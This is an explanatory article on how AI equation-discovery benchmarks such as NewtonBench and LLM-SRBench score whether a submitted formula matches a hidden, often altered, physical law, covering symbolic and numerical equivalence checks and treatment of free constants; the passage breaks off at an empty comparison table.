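# Scoring whether an AI system has recovered a hidden scientific law

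## Hidden laws, submitted equations and what a scorer compares

Equation discovery, also called symbolic regression, is the search for a formula that explains a set of measurements. Kepler did it by hand with the positions of the planets. Researchers now give the task to AI systems, especially large language models, which are programs that are trained on vast amounts of text and can also write and run code. They compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with a rule for marking the answers.

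In one family of benchmarks, the designers write down an equation, the hidden law, and generate data from it. The system under test never sees this equation. It gets either a table of inputs and outputs or access to a simulator, a program that returns the output for whatever inputs the system chooses. The system then hands in its own equation, the submission, usually as a short Python function. A scorer (algebra software, a numerical test or another language model) checks whether the submission is correct.

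In Newton's law of gravity, the force between two masses m1 and m2 falls with the square of the distance r between them. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the exponent, so that F = k·m1·m2/r^1.5 with k = 6.674 × 10⁻⁵, and puts the altered law in a simulator. A system that queries the simulator for the force between two masses of 2 gets 3.337 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 4 and 1.180 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 8. Doubling the distance divides the force by 2^1.5, or about 2.83, whereas Newton's law would divide it by 4. The system has to work out the equation from numbers like these.

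### Why the laws are invented or altered

A language model may already know a textbook law, in which case a correct submission is little evidence of discovery. AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, supplied the field's standard problems, 100 equations from the Feynman lectures on physics. SRBench, a 2021 collection by William La Cava and colleagues, combined them with a set of dynamical systems and data sets that have no scientific context.

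Modern models can recall many of the Feynman equations without seeing any data. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave ten OpenAI models only a description of each problem's variables, with units and typical ranges, and asked for the standard formula. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three of five attempts had the right structure. On average, the models recalled 58.8% of the AI Feynman formulas, and GPT-6 recalled 76%.

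Rearranging a known equation is only a partial defence against recall. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) solved Feynman equations for a different variable, and the three models they tested without data got between 2% and 7% of the results right. Zheng and colleagues later repeated the exercise with stronger models, and GPT-4.1 reached 35%. When asked for the mass of a driven oscillator, o4-mini used competent physics rather than inference from data. It recalled the expression for the oscillator's energy, averaged it over one cycle and solved for the mass.

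Changing the law itself prevents this. When Zheng and colleagues asked three models to guess NewtonBench's altered laws from a description alone, all three scored zero, even with a hint that the law differed from the real one. For a gravity law of the form (m1·m2)²/r^1.5, GPT-4.1 guessed m1·m2/r³. A blind guess is unlikely to succeed because a designer can alter a law in so many ways.

An altered law also tests whether a system will give up what it remembers. GPT-4.1, working without a code interpreter, received the two force measurements quoted above and still submitted the inverse-square law. With an interpreter, it tried 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4 and found 1.5. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same effect on a larger scale by pairing each law with an altered twin that has the same variables and input ranges. Nine language models received a preset batch of four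 experiments. They met the strictest standard, which includes recovering the exact expression, in an average of 58.6% of runs on the classical laws and in none on the altered twins. Zhao, He and colleagues attribute this gap to familiar priors. That is plausible, but some of their alterations also add nonlinear terms or interactions between inputs, and four experiments provide little data for finding them.

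### How a formula is put together

To compare formulas, a program needs them in a standard form, usually an expression tree. Operators such as multiplication or the square root are the tree's inner nodes, and variables and numbers are the end nodes. The tree for the altered gravity law has division at its root. One branch multiplies k, m1 and m2, and the other raises r to the power 1.5, so the tree has four operators and five end nodes, nine nodes in total. The program computes from the ends towards the root. For two masses of 10 at distance 4, the branch with the masses gives 6.674 × 10⁻³, the branch with the distance gives 8, and the root gives a force of 8.34 × 10⁻⁴.

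Shojaee and colleagues measure a formula's complexity by the number of nodes in its tree. Zheng and colleagues create altered laws by mutation, which means changing an operator or a number in the original law's tree. The r^1.5 law differs from Newton's law by one such change, to the exponent at the end of a branch.

The ends of a tree hold variables and numbers. Variables (here m1, m2 and r) change from one measurement to the next, and the system can read or set them. Numbers stay the same across measurements. The exponent 1.5 distinguishes this law from Newton's, while the constant k only sets the overall strength of the force. A free constant is a number like k, whose value the scorer either ignores or refits to the data before comparing anything.

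The skeleton of a formula is what remains when placeholders replace its free constants. For the altered law, the skeleton is c·m1·m2/r^1.5. If the exponent also counts as free, the skeleton becomes c₁·m1·m2/r^c₂, which is the same as that of Newton's law. The designers of each benchmark have to decide which numbers are free, because the formula alone doesn't determine this.

Skeletons can also be used during the search. In LLM-SR, one of the methods Shojaee and colleagues tested, a language model writes a skeleton as a Python function with up to ten open parameters. An ordinary optimisation routine then finds the parameter values that best fit the data, and the resulting error guides the next round of proposals.

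### Three benchmarks

**LLM-SRBench** has 239 problems. In each one, the system works from a fixed table, a description of the scientific setting and the meaning of each variable.

The 111 transformed problems come from the Feynman equations. Shojaee and colleagues swapped the roles of an input variable and the output, then used algebra software to solve for the new output. For example, the energy of an oscillator, E = ¼·m·(ω² + ω₀²)·x², becomes a formula for the mass, m = 4E/((ω² + ω₀²)·x²). The procedure gave 471 candidates. The software could not solve 53 of them, and the researchers dropped another 307 as too complex because they wanted the difficulty to come from the unfamiliar form rather than from length.

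The 128 synthetic problems cover chemistry (36), biology (24), physics (43) and materials science (25). Each hidden law combines terms a specialist would expect with terms GPT-4o made up. A reaction rate might contain the familiar −k·A², where A is a concentration, and an invented saturation term such as k·A²/(1 + β·A⁴). Numerical solvers checked that each equation had a usable solution, GPT-4o checked that it was new, and two subject experts checked that it was plausible.

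Each synthetic problem comes with 5,000 evenly spaced points. For systems that evolve in time, these run from t = 0 to t = 60, and the last 500 serve as out-of-domain test points, which lie outside the range of inputs covered by the AI system's data. Test points inside that range are in-domain. The materials problems are split by temperature instead of time.

**NewtonBench**, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, replaces the table with a simulator. It starts from 12 physical laws, including gravitation, Hooke's law for springs and Snell's law for refraction. Each law is altered through three sequences of changes, and each sequence has an easy, a medium and a hard version, which makes 108 altered laws. In one gravity sequence, the easy version changes r² to r^1.5, the medium version also squares the product of the masses, and the hard version replaces that product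 with a sum, giving k·(m1 + m2)²/r^1.5. Such changes make the equation's units inconsistent, so the designers give k new units to correct them.

Each altered law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest, the simulator returns the hidden law's output directly. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, and the agent sees only a quantity that depends on the law's output. For example, in one acoustics task the hidden law determines the speed of sound in a gas, but the simulator gives the time an echo takes to come back from a wall. The agent knows how echo time depends on speed, and has to calculate the speed from it first.

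An agent gets ten rounds of experiments, with at most 20 sets of inputs in each. The results contain no noise by default. The agent then submits one Python function that takes the variables as arguments and defines any constants inside its body. Zheng and colleagues then draw 5,000 new test points. For gravity, the masses lie between 1 and 1,000 and the distance between 1 and 10, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

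**SciLaws-Bench**, which Huang and colleagues released in September 2026, takes its problems from current research instead of textbooks. Its 118 problems span six disciplines and draw on 381 papers and roughly 8 million data points. Each problem has two versions.

The fixed-data version, SciLaws-Real, gives the system real scientific data from measurements, observations or simulations. Strictly speaking, it has no hidden law, because nobody knows the true equation. Published formulas serve as a baseline to beat, and a submission must also satisfy scientific constraints from the literature.

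The simulator version, SciLaws-Parallel, does have a hidden law. Several AI agents propose structural variants of a published formula, such as a ground-motion law for earthquakes with an added term for the energy that rock absorbs as the waves pass through it. After screening, a judge picks one variant. Its constants are fitted to the real data. Noise resampled from the scatter in those data is then added, scaled down where it would otherwise obscure the law. The system being tested starts with no observations. It can make ten calls to the simulator, and the total number of distinct inputs it may query is roughly the size of the training table in the fixed-data version.

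In 52 of the 118 problems, the data fall into groups that share one functional form but differ in some constants. One such problem concerns how crystals bend light of different wavelengths, with 11 materials to learn from and three unseen ones to test on. Free constants are part of the scientific question here, because a law that holds for all crystals must allow for the properties of each.

### What there is to compare

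Once a submission is in, a scorer could look at any of four things.

- **The written form** is the text of the formula, or its tree.
- **The function** is the rule that assigns an output to every possible input, however someone writes it down.
- **The predictions** are the outputs at a finite list of test points.
- **The account** is what the system says about its equation: which input drives what, why the form makes sense, and under which conditions it should hold.

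An equation's written form determines its function, and the function determines its predictions, but the reverse does not hold. The expressions k·m1·m2/(r·√r) and k·m1·m2/r^1.5 are the same function for any positive distance, but the first has a tree of ten nodes and the second a tree of nine. Two different functions can also give nearly the same numbers at every test point, especially when the points cover a narrow range. Measures can therefore give conflicting results for the same submission, depending on whether they compare written forms, functions or predictions.

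Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so the points alone cannot identify a function. Zheng and colleagues prove that, for their own tasks and under certain assumptions, a finite number of queries identifies both the structure and the constants of the hidden law. The proof assumes that the simulator adds no noise, that the agent can work back from what it observes to the law's output, and that the law belongs to a finite list of structures with a limited tree depth. It also assumes that some finite set of inputs distinguishes all the candidates, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. The guarantee does not carry over to noisy simulators like those of SciLaws-Parallel.

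The account is partly independent of the equation, since a system can describe the trend correctly but get the exponent wrong, or submit the exact law with a poor explanation. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for an explanation and its conditions of validity along with the equation, and they score predictions, exact expression and explanation separately. None of the four objects shows by itself where an equation came from. As Huang and colleagues point out, a formula a model remembers may look just like one it inferred.

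### Four submissions for one law

The altered gravity law makes a convenient test case for the different scoring rules. The hidden law is F = k·m1·m2/r^1.5 with k = 6.674 × 10⁻⁵, and r runs from 1 to 10. Suppose that the system's own data cover the same range. (NewtonBench itself does not limit agents in this way, and its prompt encourages them to try inputs from 10⁻³ up to 10¹⁵.) Four systems hand in four equations:

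| Submission | Equation | Departure from the hidden law |
|---|---|---|
| A | F = 3k·m1·m2/r^1.5 | the constant is three times too large |
| B | F = k·m1·m2/r^1.52 | the exponent is 1.52 instead of 1.5 |
| C | F = k·m1·m2·(−0.018 + 0.438/r + 0.580/r²) | a sum of three terms replaces r^−1.5 |
| D | F = k′·m1·m2/r² | Newton's exponent, with a refitted constant k′ |

Submission A might come from a system that worked out the structure and then made an arithmetic error. A numerical fit to noisy data can return an equation like B if nobody rounds the exponent.

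A general-purpose fitting routine might produce C if given a constant, 1/r and 1/r² as building blocks. The bracket in C equals 1 at r = 1, as r^−1.5 does, and its coefficients keep it close to r^−1.5 up to r = 10, although C contains no power of 1.5.

D is the remembered law with its constant refitted to the data. In the case above, GPT-4.1 submitted something close to D but kept the original constant. The value of k′ depends on which error the fit minimises. With distances spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a least-squares fit to the logarithms of the force gives k′ ≈ 1.78k. A least-squares fit to the forces themselves gives about 1.14k, because the large forces at short distances dominate it, and near r = 1 the two laws almost coincide.

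## Exact equivalence: when two formulas are the same function

The strictest scoring rule requires a submission to be the same function as the hidden law. Two formulas are equivalent on a domain (a stated set of inputs) if both are defined and have equal values at every point in it.

Comparing formulas as text or trees is stricter still, and it rejects correct answers. Holt, Qian and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Generative Symbolic Regression*, list some of the forms their system produced when the true equation was (3/2)·x1·x2, including x2·(x1·x2/(x2 + x2) + x1), which simplifies to the true equation. They point out that x1 + x2 and x2 + x1 are different when written as lists of symbols. Swapping branches in a tree can handle that case, but x1·x2 + x1·x3 and x1·(x2 + x3) still have different trees.

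### Why the domain matters

The formulas √(x²) and x are equal when x is zero or positive, but at x = −3 the first gives 3 and the second gives −3. They are therefore the same function if x is a mass or a distance, but not if x is the displacement of a spring, which can be negative.

The formulas x²/x and x agree everywhere except at zero, where x²/x is undefined, so they are equivalent exactly when the domain excludes zero. A Python function that computes x²/x stops with an error at zero, while one that returns x gives 0.

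SymPy, the free Python library that most of these benchmarks use, assumes by default that a variable may be any complex number. It therefore leaves √(x²) as it is unless the user declares x to be positive, which is too strict for a law about masses, since masses are positive. But it cancels x²/x to x as soon as it parses the formula, which is too lenient when the domain includes zero, where x²/x is undefined.

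### The computer-algebra check

The usual check has three steps.

1. **Parse.** The software turns the submission into an expression tree. A short formula is easy to parse, but a Python function with loops or if-statements may not reduce to a single formula at all. *SymbolicArena* (2026) gives a submission no credit if it does not parse.
2. **Simplify.** The software forms the hidden law minus the submission, or the hidden law divided by it. It then expands brackets, cancels common factors and applies identities such as sin²x + cos²x = 1.
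3. **Compare.** If the difference comes out as 0, the formulas are equivalent. Some benchmarks also accept other constants.

Suppose a system submits k·m1·m2/(r·√r) for the altered gravity law. SymPy combines r·√r into r^(3/2), and subtracting the true formula leaves 0. This check can fail if the exponent is written as 1.5 in one formula and 3/2 in the other, because SymPy treats the decimal and the fraction as different objects and keeps the decimal unless told to convert it. A careful scorer converts one into the other before subtracting.

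### SRBench's symbolic solution and the recovery rate

The most widely copied rule comes from SRBench. La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021), in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, call a submission a symbolic solution if it does not reduce to a constant and meets at least one of two conditions:

- the hidden law minus the submission is a constant, or
- the hidden law divided by the submission is a constant other than zero.

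Submission A, with a constant three times too large, passes because the ratio is 1/3 everywhere. Submission B fails because its ratio, r^0.02, rises from 1 to 1.047 as r goes from 1 to 10. C fails because neither its difference nor its ratio is constant, and D, the refitted inverse-square law, fails because its ratio grows with √r.

The rule accepts k·m1·m2/r^1.5 + 5, although this formula gives two masses of 10 at distance 4 a force of about 5 instead of 0.0008. It also allows a shift or a rescaling but, oddly, not both. If F is the hidden law, the rule accepts 3F and F + 5 but rejects 3F + 5. It also rejects formulas with a wrong constant inside them, such as an exponent or a decay rate, although some other benchmarks ignore such errors.

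A stricter standard requires the difference to be exactly zero, so A fails too. Researchers usually report results under this standard as a recovery rate, the percentage of runs in which the system found the true equation. Holt and colleagues take the measure from Petersen's *Deep symbolic regression* (2019) and apply what they call the strictest definition of symbolic equivalence. They ran their system 40 times on each of eight Feynman equations with five inputs and recovered the true equation in 223 of 320 runs, a rate of 69.69%. An equation found in half of its runs adds half as much to this rate as one found every time.

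Papers that report a "recovery rate" don't all use the same rule, though. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) also reports one, but it uses SRBench's definition, which would accept A.

### Correct answers that the algebra misses

La Cava and colleagues gave each final model an extra hour of computing time for simplification and checking. Even so, they warn that SymPy's simplification is imperfect and that their measure may miss some correct solutions.

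In *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking*, Martinek (2025) gives examples of equivalent forms on which SRBench's test fails. Two formulas differ only in that one has v4² − v5² where the other has (v4 − v5)·(v4 + v5). Another example has four ways to write the bell curve, including 0.39894·exp(−v²/2) and 0.39894/√(exp(v²)). These agree for every real v but not for every complex v, so the default assumption about variables can matter here too.

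A third pair raises a different problem:

- −v1/(3.3356 × 10⁻⁹·v2 − 1)
- −2.9979 × 10⁸·v1/(v2 − 2.9979 × 10⁸)

Both formulas describe the same law, which contains the speed of light. But rounding the constants to five digits makes them slightly different functions, because 3.3356 × 10⁻⁹ times 2.9979 × 10⁸ is 0.99998 instead of 1. A strict check is therefore right to reject the pair as written, although a physicist could correctly accept it.

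Martinek's remedy is a list of accepted forms for each law. A candidate must first predict the test data with a relative error below one part in a hundred million. SymPy then simplifies it, a program rounds its constants to five significant digits, and the result has to match an entry on the list. If nothing matches, the program saves the candidate for a person to inspect later and add to the list if it is correct. Accepted forms may have at most 20% more operators and operands than the reference, so a much longer equivalent doesn't count. When the paper came out, a version of the law of cosines had eight accepted forms, including one that replaces a cosine with a sine shifted by 1.5708 (π/2 rounded to five digits).

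With these lists, the search program SymbolicRegression.jl found 44.7% of the laws, compared with 26.7% in an earlier study of the same problems. Not all of the gain comes from better marking, because Martinek also limited the search to formulas at most 50% more complex than the right answer. That limit makes the search easier and gives the program information about the answer's size.

*SURFACEBENCH* (2025) uses GPT-4o instead of algebra to judge whether two formulas are equivalent, because exact matching misses too many valid forms.

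### Equality graphs

A simplifier rewrites a formula one step at a time and discards the earlier versions. If it chooses a bad rewrite, it may never reach the form that would have matched the other formula. An equality graph avoids this by keeping all the versions.

*EGG-SR* (Jiang, Wang and Xue, 2025) starts from a set of rewrite rules, each of which replaces one pattern with another. Two formulas are equivalent under the rules if a finite number of replacements turns one into the other. A graph groups equivalent sub-expressions into classes, and each operation in the graph points to the classes of its inputs instead of to particular expressions.

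To apply the rule log(a·b) → log(a) + log(b) to log(x1³·x2²), the program finds the part of the graph that matches the left side, with a = x1³ and b = x2². It adds log(x1³) + log(x2²) to the graph and merges the new expression into the class of the old one. The graph now holds both formulas but stores x1³ and x2² only once. The program repeats this with every rule until nothing new appears or it reaches a round limit. Because the formulas share parts, a compact graph can represent exponentially many of them.

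Jiang and colleagues use these graphs to stop a search from exploring the same function twice. A scorer could also use them by entering the hidden law and the submission and checking whether they end up in the same class. If they do not, this shows only that the rules failed to connect them within the limit.

The verdict would also depend on the rules holding across the domain. The paper's opening example treats log(x1²·x2³) and 2·log(x1) + 3·log(x2) as the same function. At x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, the first is 0 but the second has no real value. Another rule replaces a/a with 1, which fails when a is zero.

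### Why no checker is complete

Adding more rules can't solve the problem entirely. Daniel Richardson proved the central result in *Some undecidable problems involving elementary functions of a real variable* (1968). It concerns all the expressions that one can write with:

- the rational numbers, π and ln 2,
- one real variable x,
- addition, multiplication and the nesting of one function inside another, and
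- the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions.

As MathWorld states the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every expression E of this kind, whether E is zero for every x. Two formulas are the same function when their difference, E, is zero for every x.

Later work needed fewer ingredients. According to the mathematician Laczkovich, ln 2 and the exponential became unnecessary after the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem in 1970, which showed that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. No general method can decide whether a function f is ever positive, even when f is built only from 1, π, x and sine, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and nesting. *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions* then showed how to do without π.

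The absolute value turns this into a question about equivalence. The expression |f| + f equals 2f where f is positive and zero everywhere else, so it is identical to zero exactly when f is never positive. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore decide whether f is ever positive, which no algorithm can do, so no such checker can exist. Since |f| is √(f²), the theorem applies to any benchmark that allows sines and square roots to be combined freely.

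The theorem matters less for scoring than it may seem to. It rules out a single method that works for every formula, but it doesn't make any particular pair of formulas undecidable. If two formulas in Richardson's class differ anywhere, a program that tries more and more points at increasing precision will eventually find a difference, so only equality can be impossible to prove.

Hidden laws are also short, and many belong to families for which a complete method of checking equivalence exists. In the gravity example, let t = r^(1/50). Then r^1.5 is t⁷⁵ and r^1.52 is t⁷⁶, so A, B, C and D all become ratios of polynomials in t. Expanding them and comparing coefficients settles every case. When SymPy misses an equivalence between two short formulas, the likely cause is a missing rule, a wrong assumption about a variable or a time limit.

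### Testing at random points

A program can quickly check whether two polynomials are the same by evaluating both at random points instead of doing algebra. A polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots unless it is zero everywhere, so two different polynomials of degree 10 or less, whose difference also has degree 10 or less, agree at no more than 10 points. If the program picks a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000 at random, the chance that they agree there is at most 10 in a million. The chance that they agree at two independently picked numbers is at most one in ten billion. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this argument to several variables. The test never rejects a correct answer if the arithmetic is exact.

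The same reasoning shows that submission C is a different function from the hidden law. With s = √r, the two are equal only where −0.018s⁴ + 0.438s² − s + 0.580 = 0. This equation has at most four solutions, and three of them correspond to distances from 1 to 10, at r = 1, r ≈ 3 and just below r = 10. At any other distance in the range, the two formulas give different forces.

Other functions have no such limit on the number of points where they can agree. For example, x and x + sin(πx) are equal at every whole number, so testing whole numbers will never tell them apart. Testing random real numbers would quickly distinguish this pair, but other pairs can differ only in a small region, and no general rule gives the number of points needed to find it.

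### ERBench: algebra against sampling

Kahlmeyer and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their symbolic check applies SRBench's definition and tries several ways of simplifying. If SymPy can't prove equivalence in time, the submission fails. Their numerical check evaluates the hidden law f and the submission g at 1,000 random points, with every input between −100 and 100. It computes f − g and f/g at each point and accepts g if the variance of either quantity is close to zero.

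They argue that each check errs in only one direction. The symbolic check can miss an equivalence but never accepts a wrong formula, so its recovery rate is a lower bound on the true rate. The numerical check can accept a wrong formula but never rejects a correct one, so its rate is an upper bound.

To compare the two checks, they took Feynman equations and wrote an equivalent and a non-equivalent formula for each. Both checks classified every pair correctly. The symbolic check took 2.55 seconds on average and the numerical one 0.03 seconds, so the benchmark uses only the numerical check. On the benchmark's 1,000 secret formulas, the search program PySR recovered 29%, gplearn recovered 5%, and the other three symbolic regression programs recovered none.

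The perfect scores are weak evidence, because the test pairs were easy. The equivalent partners came from SymPy's own operations, such as expanding and factoring, which SymPy was likely to be able to undo. The non-equivalent partners had x0 + 1 in place of x0, which usually changes the output almost everywhere. None of the pairs came from a real system's output, where rounded constants and near misses are common.

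The check can accept a wrong formula that differs from the law only in a small region. For example, x + y + z and x + y + z + exp(−(x² + y² + z²)) differ by 1 at the origin, but by less than 10⁻¹⁶ at any point more than about 6.1 from it. Only about one in 8,500 points in the sampling cube is within that distance, so about 89% of the time 1,000 random points all miss the region and the check accepts the wrong formula.

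Very small outputs cause the same kind of error. One of the laws in Martinek's collection has a leading constant of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵⁷. If the tolerance is a fixed number such as 10⁻⁹, almost any formula with outputs that small passes the difference test.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues allow for errors of this kind. But the claim that the numerical check never rejects a correct answer holds only if the arithmetic is exact and the sampling range suits the law. It can fail in at least three ways:

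- **Rounding.** Under SRBench's definition, e^x + 5 is a solution for e^x. At x = 100, e^x is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, and ordinary computer arithmetic loses the 5 entirely. The computed difference is 5 at some points and 0 at others, the ratio varies as well, and the check rejects the submission.
- **Points outside the law's domain.** √(m1²)·m2 equals m1·m2 for any real masses. The sampling range includes negative values of m1, where the two have opposite signs, so the check rejects a submission that is correct for every mass that exists.
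- **Undefined points.** The altered gravity law has no real value when r is negative, which is the case for half of the sampled points. If a program leaves those points in, the variance is not a number, and even an exact copy of the law fails. If it drops them, it must also decide what to do where only one of the two formulas has a value.

The symbolic check can also accept a wrong formula unless it uses exact numbers and valid rules. Fitted constants are rarely exact, and many scorers round them. Before it compares terms, *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) replaces any decimal within 0.001 of a simple fraction with that fraction, and removes added terms smaller than 10⁻⁶. This sensibly turns log(x² + 1.0000081) into log(x² + 1), but it would also turn an exponent of 1.4995 into 1.5, and it would delete Newton's law of gravitation if the constant had its real value of 6.674 × 10⁻¹¹.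 Even without rounding, a check that cancels x²/x to x treats the two as the same function, although x²/x has no value at zero.

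## Equivalence up to constants

An exact check rejects submission A because its constant is three times too large, even though the rest of the formula is right. Several benchmarks accept answers like A by ignoring the values of some or all of the constants when they compare a submission with the hidden law.

### Why benchmarks ignore the values

Zheng and colleagues ignore the values of physical constants in NewtonBench because they are hard to determine precisely from data. The usual obstacle is noise. Suppose a system measures the altered gravitational force 200 times, the most NewtonBench allows, with a random error of about 1% each time. Even if it knows the exponent, averaging leaves the constant k uncertain by about 0.07%. The data support 6.67 × 10⁻⁵ but not the final 4 in 6.674 × 10⁻⁵.

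This reason does not apply to NewtonBench's default setting, where the simulator adds no noise and returns up to 16 digits. A single measurement with both masses and the distance set to 1 gives k directly. The benchmark's proof of solvability covers the constants as well as the structure. When Zheng and colleagues added noise, ignoring constants gave limited protection. At a noise level of just 0.0001, GPT-5-mini's symbolic accuracy fell by 12% to 16%.

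A better reason to ignore the values of constants is that in many benchmarks they have no scientific meaning. For the synthetic part of LLM-SRBench, Shojaee and colleagues settled the structure of each equation first and then drew its coefficients at random from plausible ranges. The language model also often doesn't choose the values in its answer. In LLM-SR, an optimisation routine sets them, starting with every parameter at 1, and it can get stuck far from the best fit. Scoring the values would therefore partly measure how well this routine works.

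### One-way and two-way equivalence

A formula with free constants stands for a family of functions, one for each choice of values. We write the law as f(x; a), where x is the list of variables and a the list of free constants, and the submission as g(x; b).

The simplest definition calls the two equivalent if some values of a and b make them the same function. That is too loose. The formulas c·m1·m2/r^1.5 and c·m1·m2/r² are both zero everywhere when c = 0, so Newton's law would count as a correct answer for the altered one. Two stricter definitions avoid this:

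- **One-way equivalence:** some choice of b makes g(x; b) equal to the hidden law, with the law's constants at their true values, for every x in the domain.
- **Two-way equivalence:** the two families coincide, so every function that one formula can produce by varying its free constants, the other can produce too.

Suppose the law has the form c1·x, where the true value of c1 is 2, and the submission is c0 + c1·x + c2·x². The submission passes the one-way test because it becomes 2x when c0 and c2 are zero and c1 is 2. It fails the two-way test because it can also produce 1 + x², which c1·x cannot.

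The one-way test therefore rewards vague answers. With suitable constants, the formula c0·m1^c1·m2^c2·r^c3 equals Newton's law, the r^1.5 law and every other product of powers of the three variables. It passes even for one of NewtonBench's altered gravity laws, k·m1/r², which doesn't depend on m2, because c2 can be set to 0. A system could therefore pass without finding out which inputs matter.

The two-way test depends on which values the constants may take. NewtonBench tells its model judge to treat (C·x1·x2)²/x3² and C·(x1·x2)²/x3² as equivalent. That is right if constants must be positive, because C = 0.0082 in the first formula gives almost the same function as C = 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ in the second. But if C may be any real number, the formulas aren't equivalent, because only the second can produce negative outputs. The example also shows why a scorer shouldn't compare constants directly, since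 two very different values of C can describe the same law.

A program can run both tests by refitting. For the one-way test, it computes noise-free outputs from the hidden law, refits the submission's free constants to them and checks whether any error remains. For the two-way test, it also gives the submission's constants random values and tries to fit the law's skeleton to the result. If the values are 1, 2 and 3, the submission becomes 1 + 2x + 3x². No multiple of x fits that, so the submission fails. A remaining error does not quite prove that the two differ, because the optimiser may have missed the best values.

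### Terms with coefficients near zero

Fitted coefficients are rarely exactly zero. Given data from the law 2x, a system might submit 0.002 + 1.999x − 0.001x². A person would probably call this 2x with some fitting error, but the two-way test rejects it. A scorer could delete the small terms before testing if it could identify which ones are spurious.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization*, prove a condition under which a small coefficient shows that a term is not in the law. They use it during the search to train a language model to stop proposing redundant terms, but the reasoning also applies to scoring. The proof assumes that the law is a sum of known building blocks and that every true coefficient has a size between A and B. If a term belongs to the law, the size of its fitted coefficient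 can fall below A only to the extent that other terms approximate it on the data. A term is therefore spurious if the size of its coefficient is less than A minus an allowance for this overlap.

The allowance can be large. Suppose the terms are 1, x and x², x is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the true coefficients are between 1 and 2 in size. The overlap between two terms is the average of their product divided by the average square of the term under test. For the constant term, the overlap with x² is 1/3, so the allowance is about 2/3 and a fitted constant below about 0.33 is spurious. For the x² term, the overlap with the constant is 5/3, so the allowance exceeds 3. This is more than A, so the condition can't exclude x² however small its coefficient. Measurement noise would require a further allowance that the condition does not include.

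In practice, Wang and colleagues use a simpler rule, which penalises any term whose coefficient is less than a set share of the total size of all the coefficients. This rule depends on the units. Switching x from metres to millimetres divides the coefficient of x by a thousand and that of x² by a million, so a term can fall below the threshold even though the law hasn't changed. Comparing how much each term contributes to the output over the test range would be safer.

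Another option is to keep the submission's numbers fixed and let only the law's constants vary. The submission is then a single function, and it passes if some permitted values of a make f(x; a) equal to it. Vague formulas lose their advantage because each of their exponents now has a definite value. Fitted terms that are almost zero still need a tolerance. The main advantage of this option is that the benchmark's designers only have to decide which numbers are free in their own law.

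### Which numbers belong to the law

One reason to treat k and the exponent differently is that the value of k depends partly on the choice of units. Measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies k by 100^1.5, or 1,000, but leaves the exponent at 1.5.

This argument doesn't settle every case. The ¼ in the oscillator energy E = ¼·m·(ω² + ω₀²)·x² is also independent of units, and a physicist can derive it, but a rule that lets all multiplying factors vary would accept ½ in its place.

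NewtonBench's rule is close to the distinction that units suggest. Under its instructions, constants are interchangeable if they play the same role, such as scaling the output. Exponents must match exactly, and the instructions give 4 versus 4.03 and 2 versus 2.02 as examples of mismatches. A submission can pass without any constant, because one worked example treats an unwritten factor of 1 as equivalent to the law's C. For the altered gravity law, m1·m2/r^1.5 would therefore count as correct, although the forces it predicts are about 15,000 times too large.

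NewtonBench has to count exponents as structure, because many of its alterations change nothing else. One sequence based on Coulomb's law, k·q1·q2/r² for two electric charges, runs as follows:

- easy: k·q1³·q2/r²
- medium: k·q1³·q2²/r^2.5
- hard: k·q1³·q2²/r^e, where e is Euler's number, about 2.71828

If exponents were free, all three would have the same skeleton as the original law, c1·q1^c2·q2^c3/r^c4. A system could then pass the hard version by recalling the textbook formula.

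Some constants scale only one term of a sum, so they are neither exponents nor overall scale factors. Malus's law gives the intensity of light after it passes through a polarising filter at an angle θ, and one sequence of altered versions goes from I0·(sin θ + cos θ)² (easy) to I0·(2 sin θ + cos θ)² (medium) to I0·(2 sin θ + 1.5 cos θ)² (hard). The three laws differ only in the coefficients inside the brackets, which determine the angle at which the light is brightest: 45° in the first, about 63° in the second and about 53° in the third. No change to I0 can turn one law into another, so they are different laws if only the overall scale is free. But if "the same role" includes scaling one term of a sum, all three have the same answer. The instructions do not specify which reading applies. Allowing only the overall scale to vary is more sensible, because the other reading would make the alterations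 pointless.

### Placeholders in LLM-SRBench

In LLM-SRBench, GPT-4o judges equivalence after preprocessing removes comments from the submission and replaces constants with placeholders. Shojaee and colleagues say this leaves only the logical structure and mathematical relations. Their description doesn't specify whether an exponent counts as a constant.

The difference matters even for the ordinary terms in the chemistry problems. A reaction with rate −k·A is first-order, and one with rate −k·A² is second-order. Halving the starting concentration doubles the time it takes for half the substance to disappear in a second-order reaction, but that time is the same at any starting concentration in a first-order one. With free exponents, both rates become −c1·A^c2, so a chemist could not learn the order of the reaction from a pass.

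The way a system writes its code can also affect the verdict. In an LLM-SR skeleton, the language model may write the exponent in the gravity law as r**2 or as r**params[1], where params is the list of open parameters. In the second version the exponent is already a placeholder, so the skeleton doesn't show whether the fit returned 1.5 or 2. Replacing every written number with a placeholder can also give the same function two different skeletons, because r**0.5 becomes r**c but sqrt(r) contains no number to replace. A scorer can avoid both problems by putting the fitted values back into the formula and then freeing only the constants on a fixed list.

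The highest symbolic accuracy in LLM-SRBench is 31.5%, which LLM-SR reached with GPT-4o-mini on the transformed problems. If the scoring treated exponents as free constants, some of the answers counted as correct could be like B or D.

### The four submissions under each rule

The verdicts on the four gravity submissions depend on whether exponents are free and, if so, whether the test is one-way or two-way.

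| Submission | Exponents fixed, other constants free | All numbers free, two-way | All numbers free, one-way |
|---|---|---|---|
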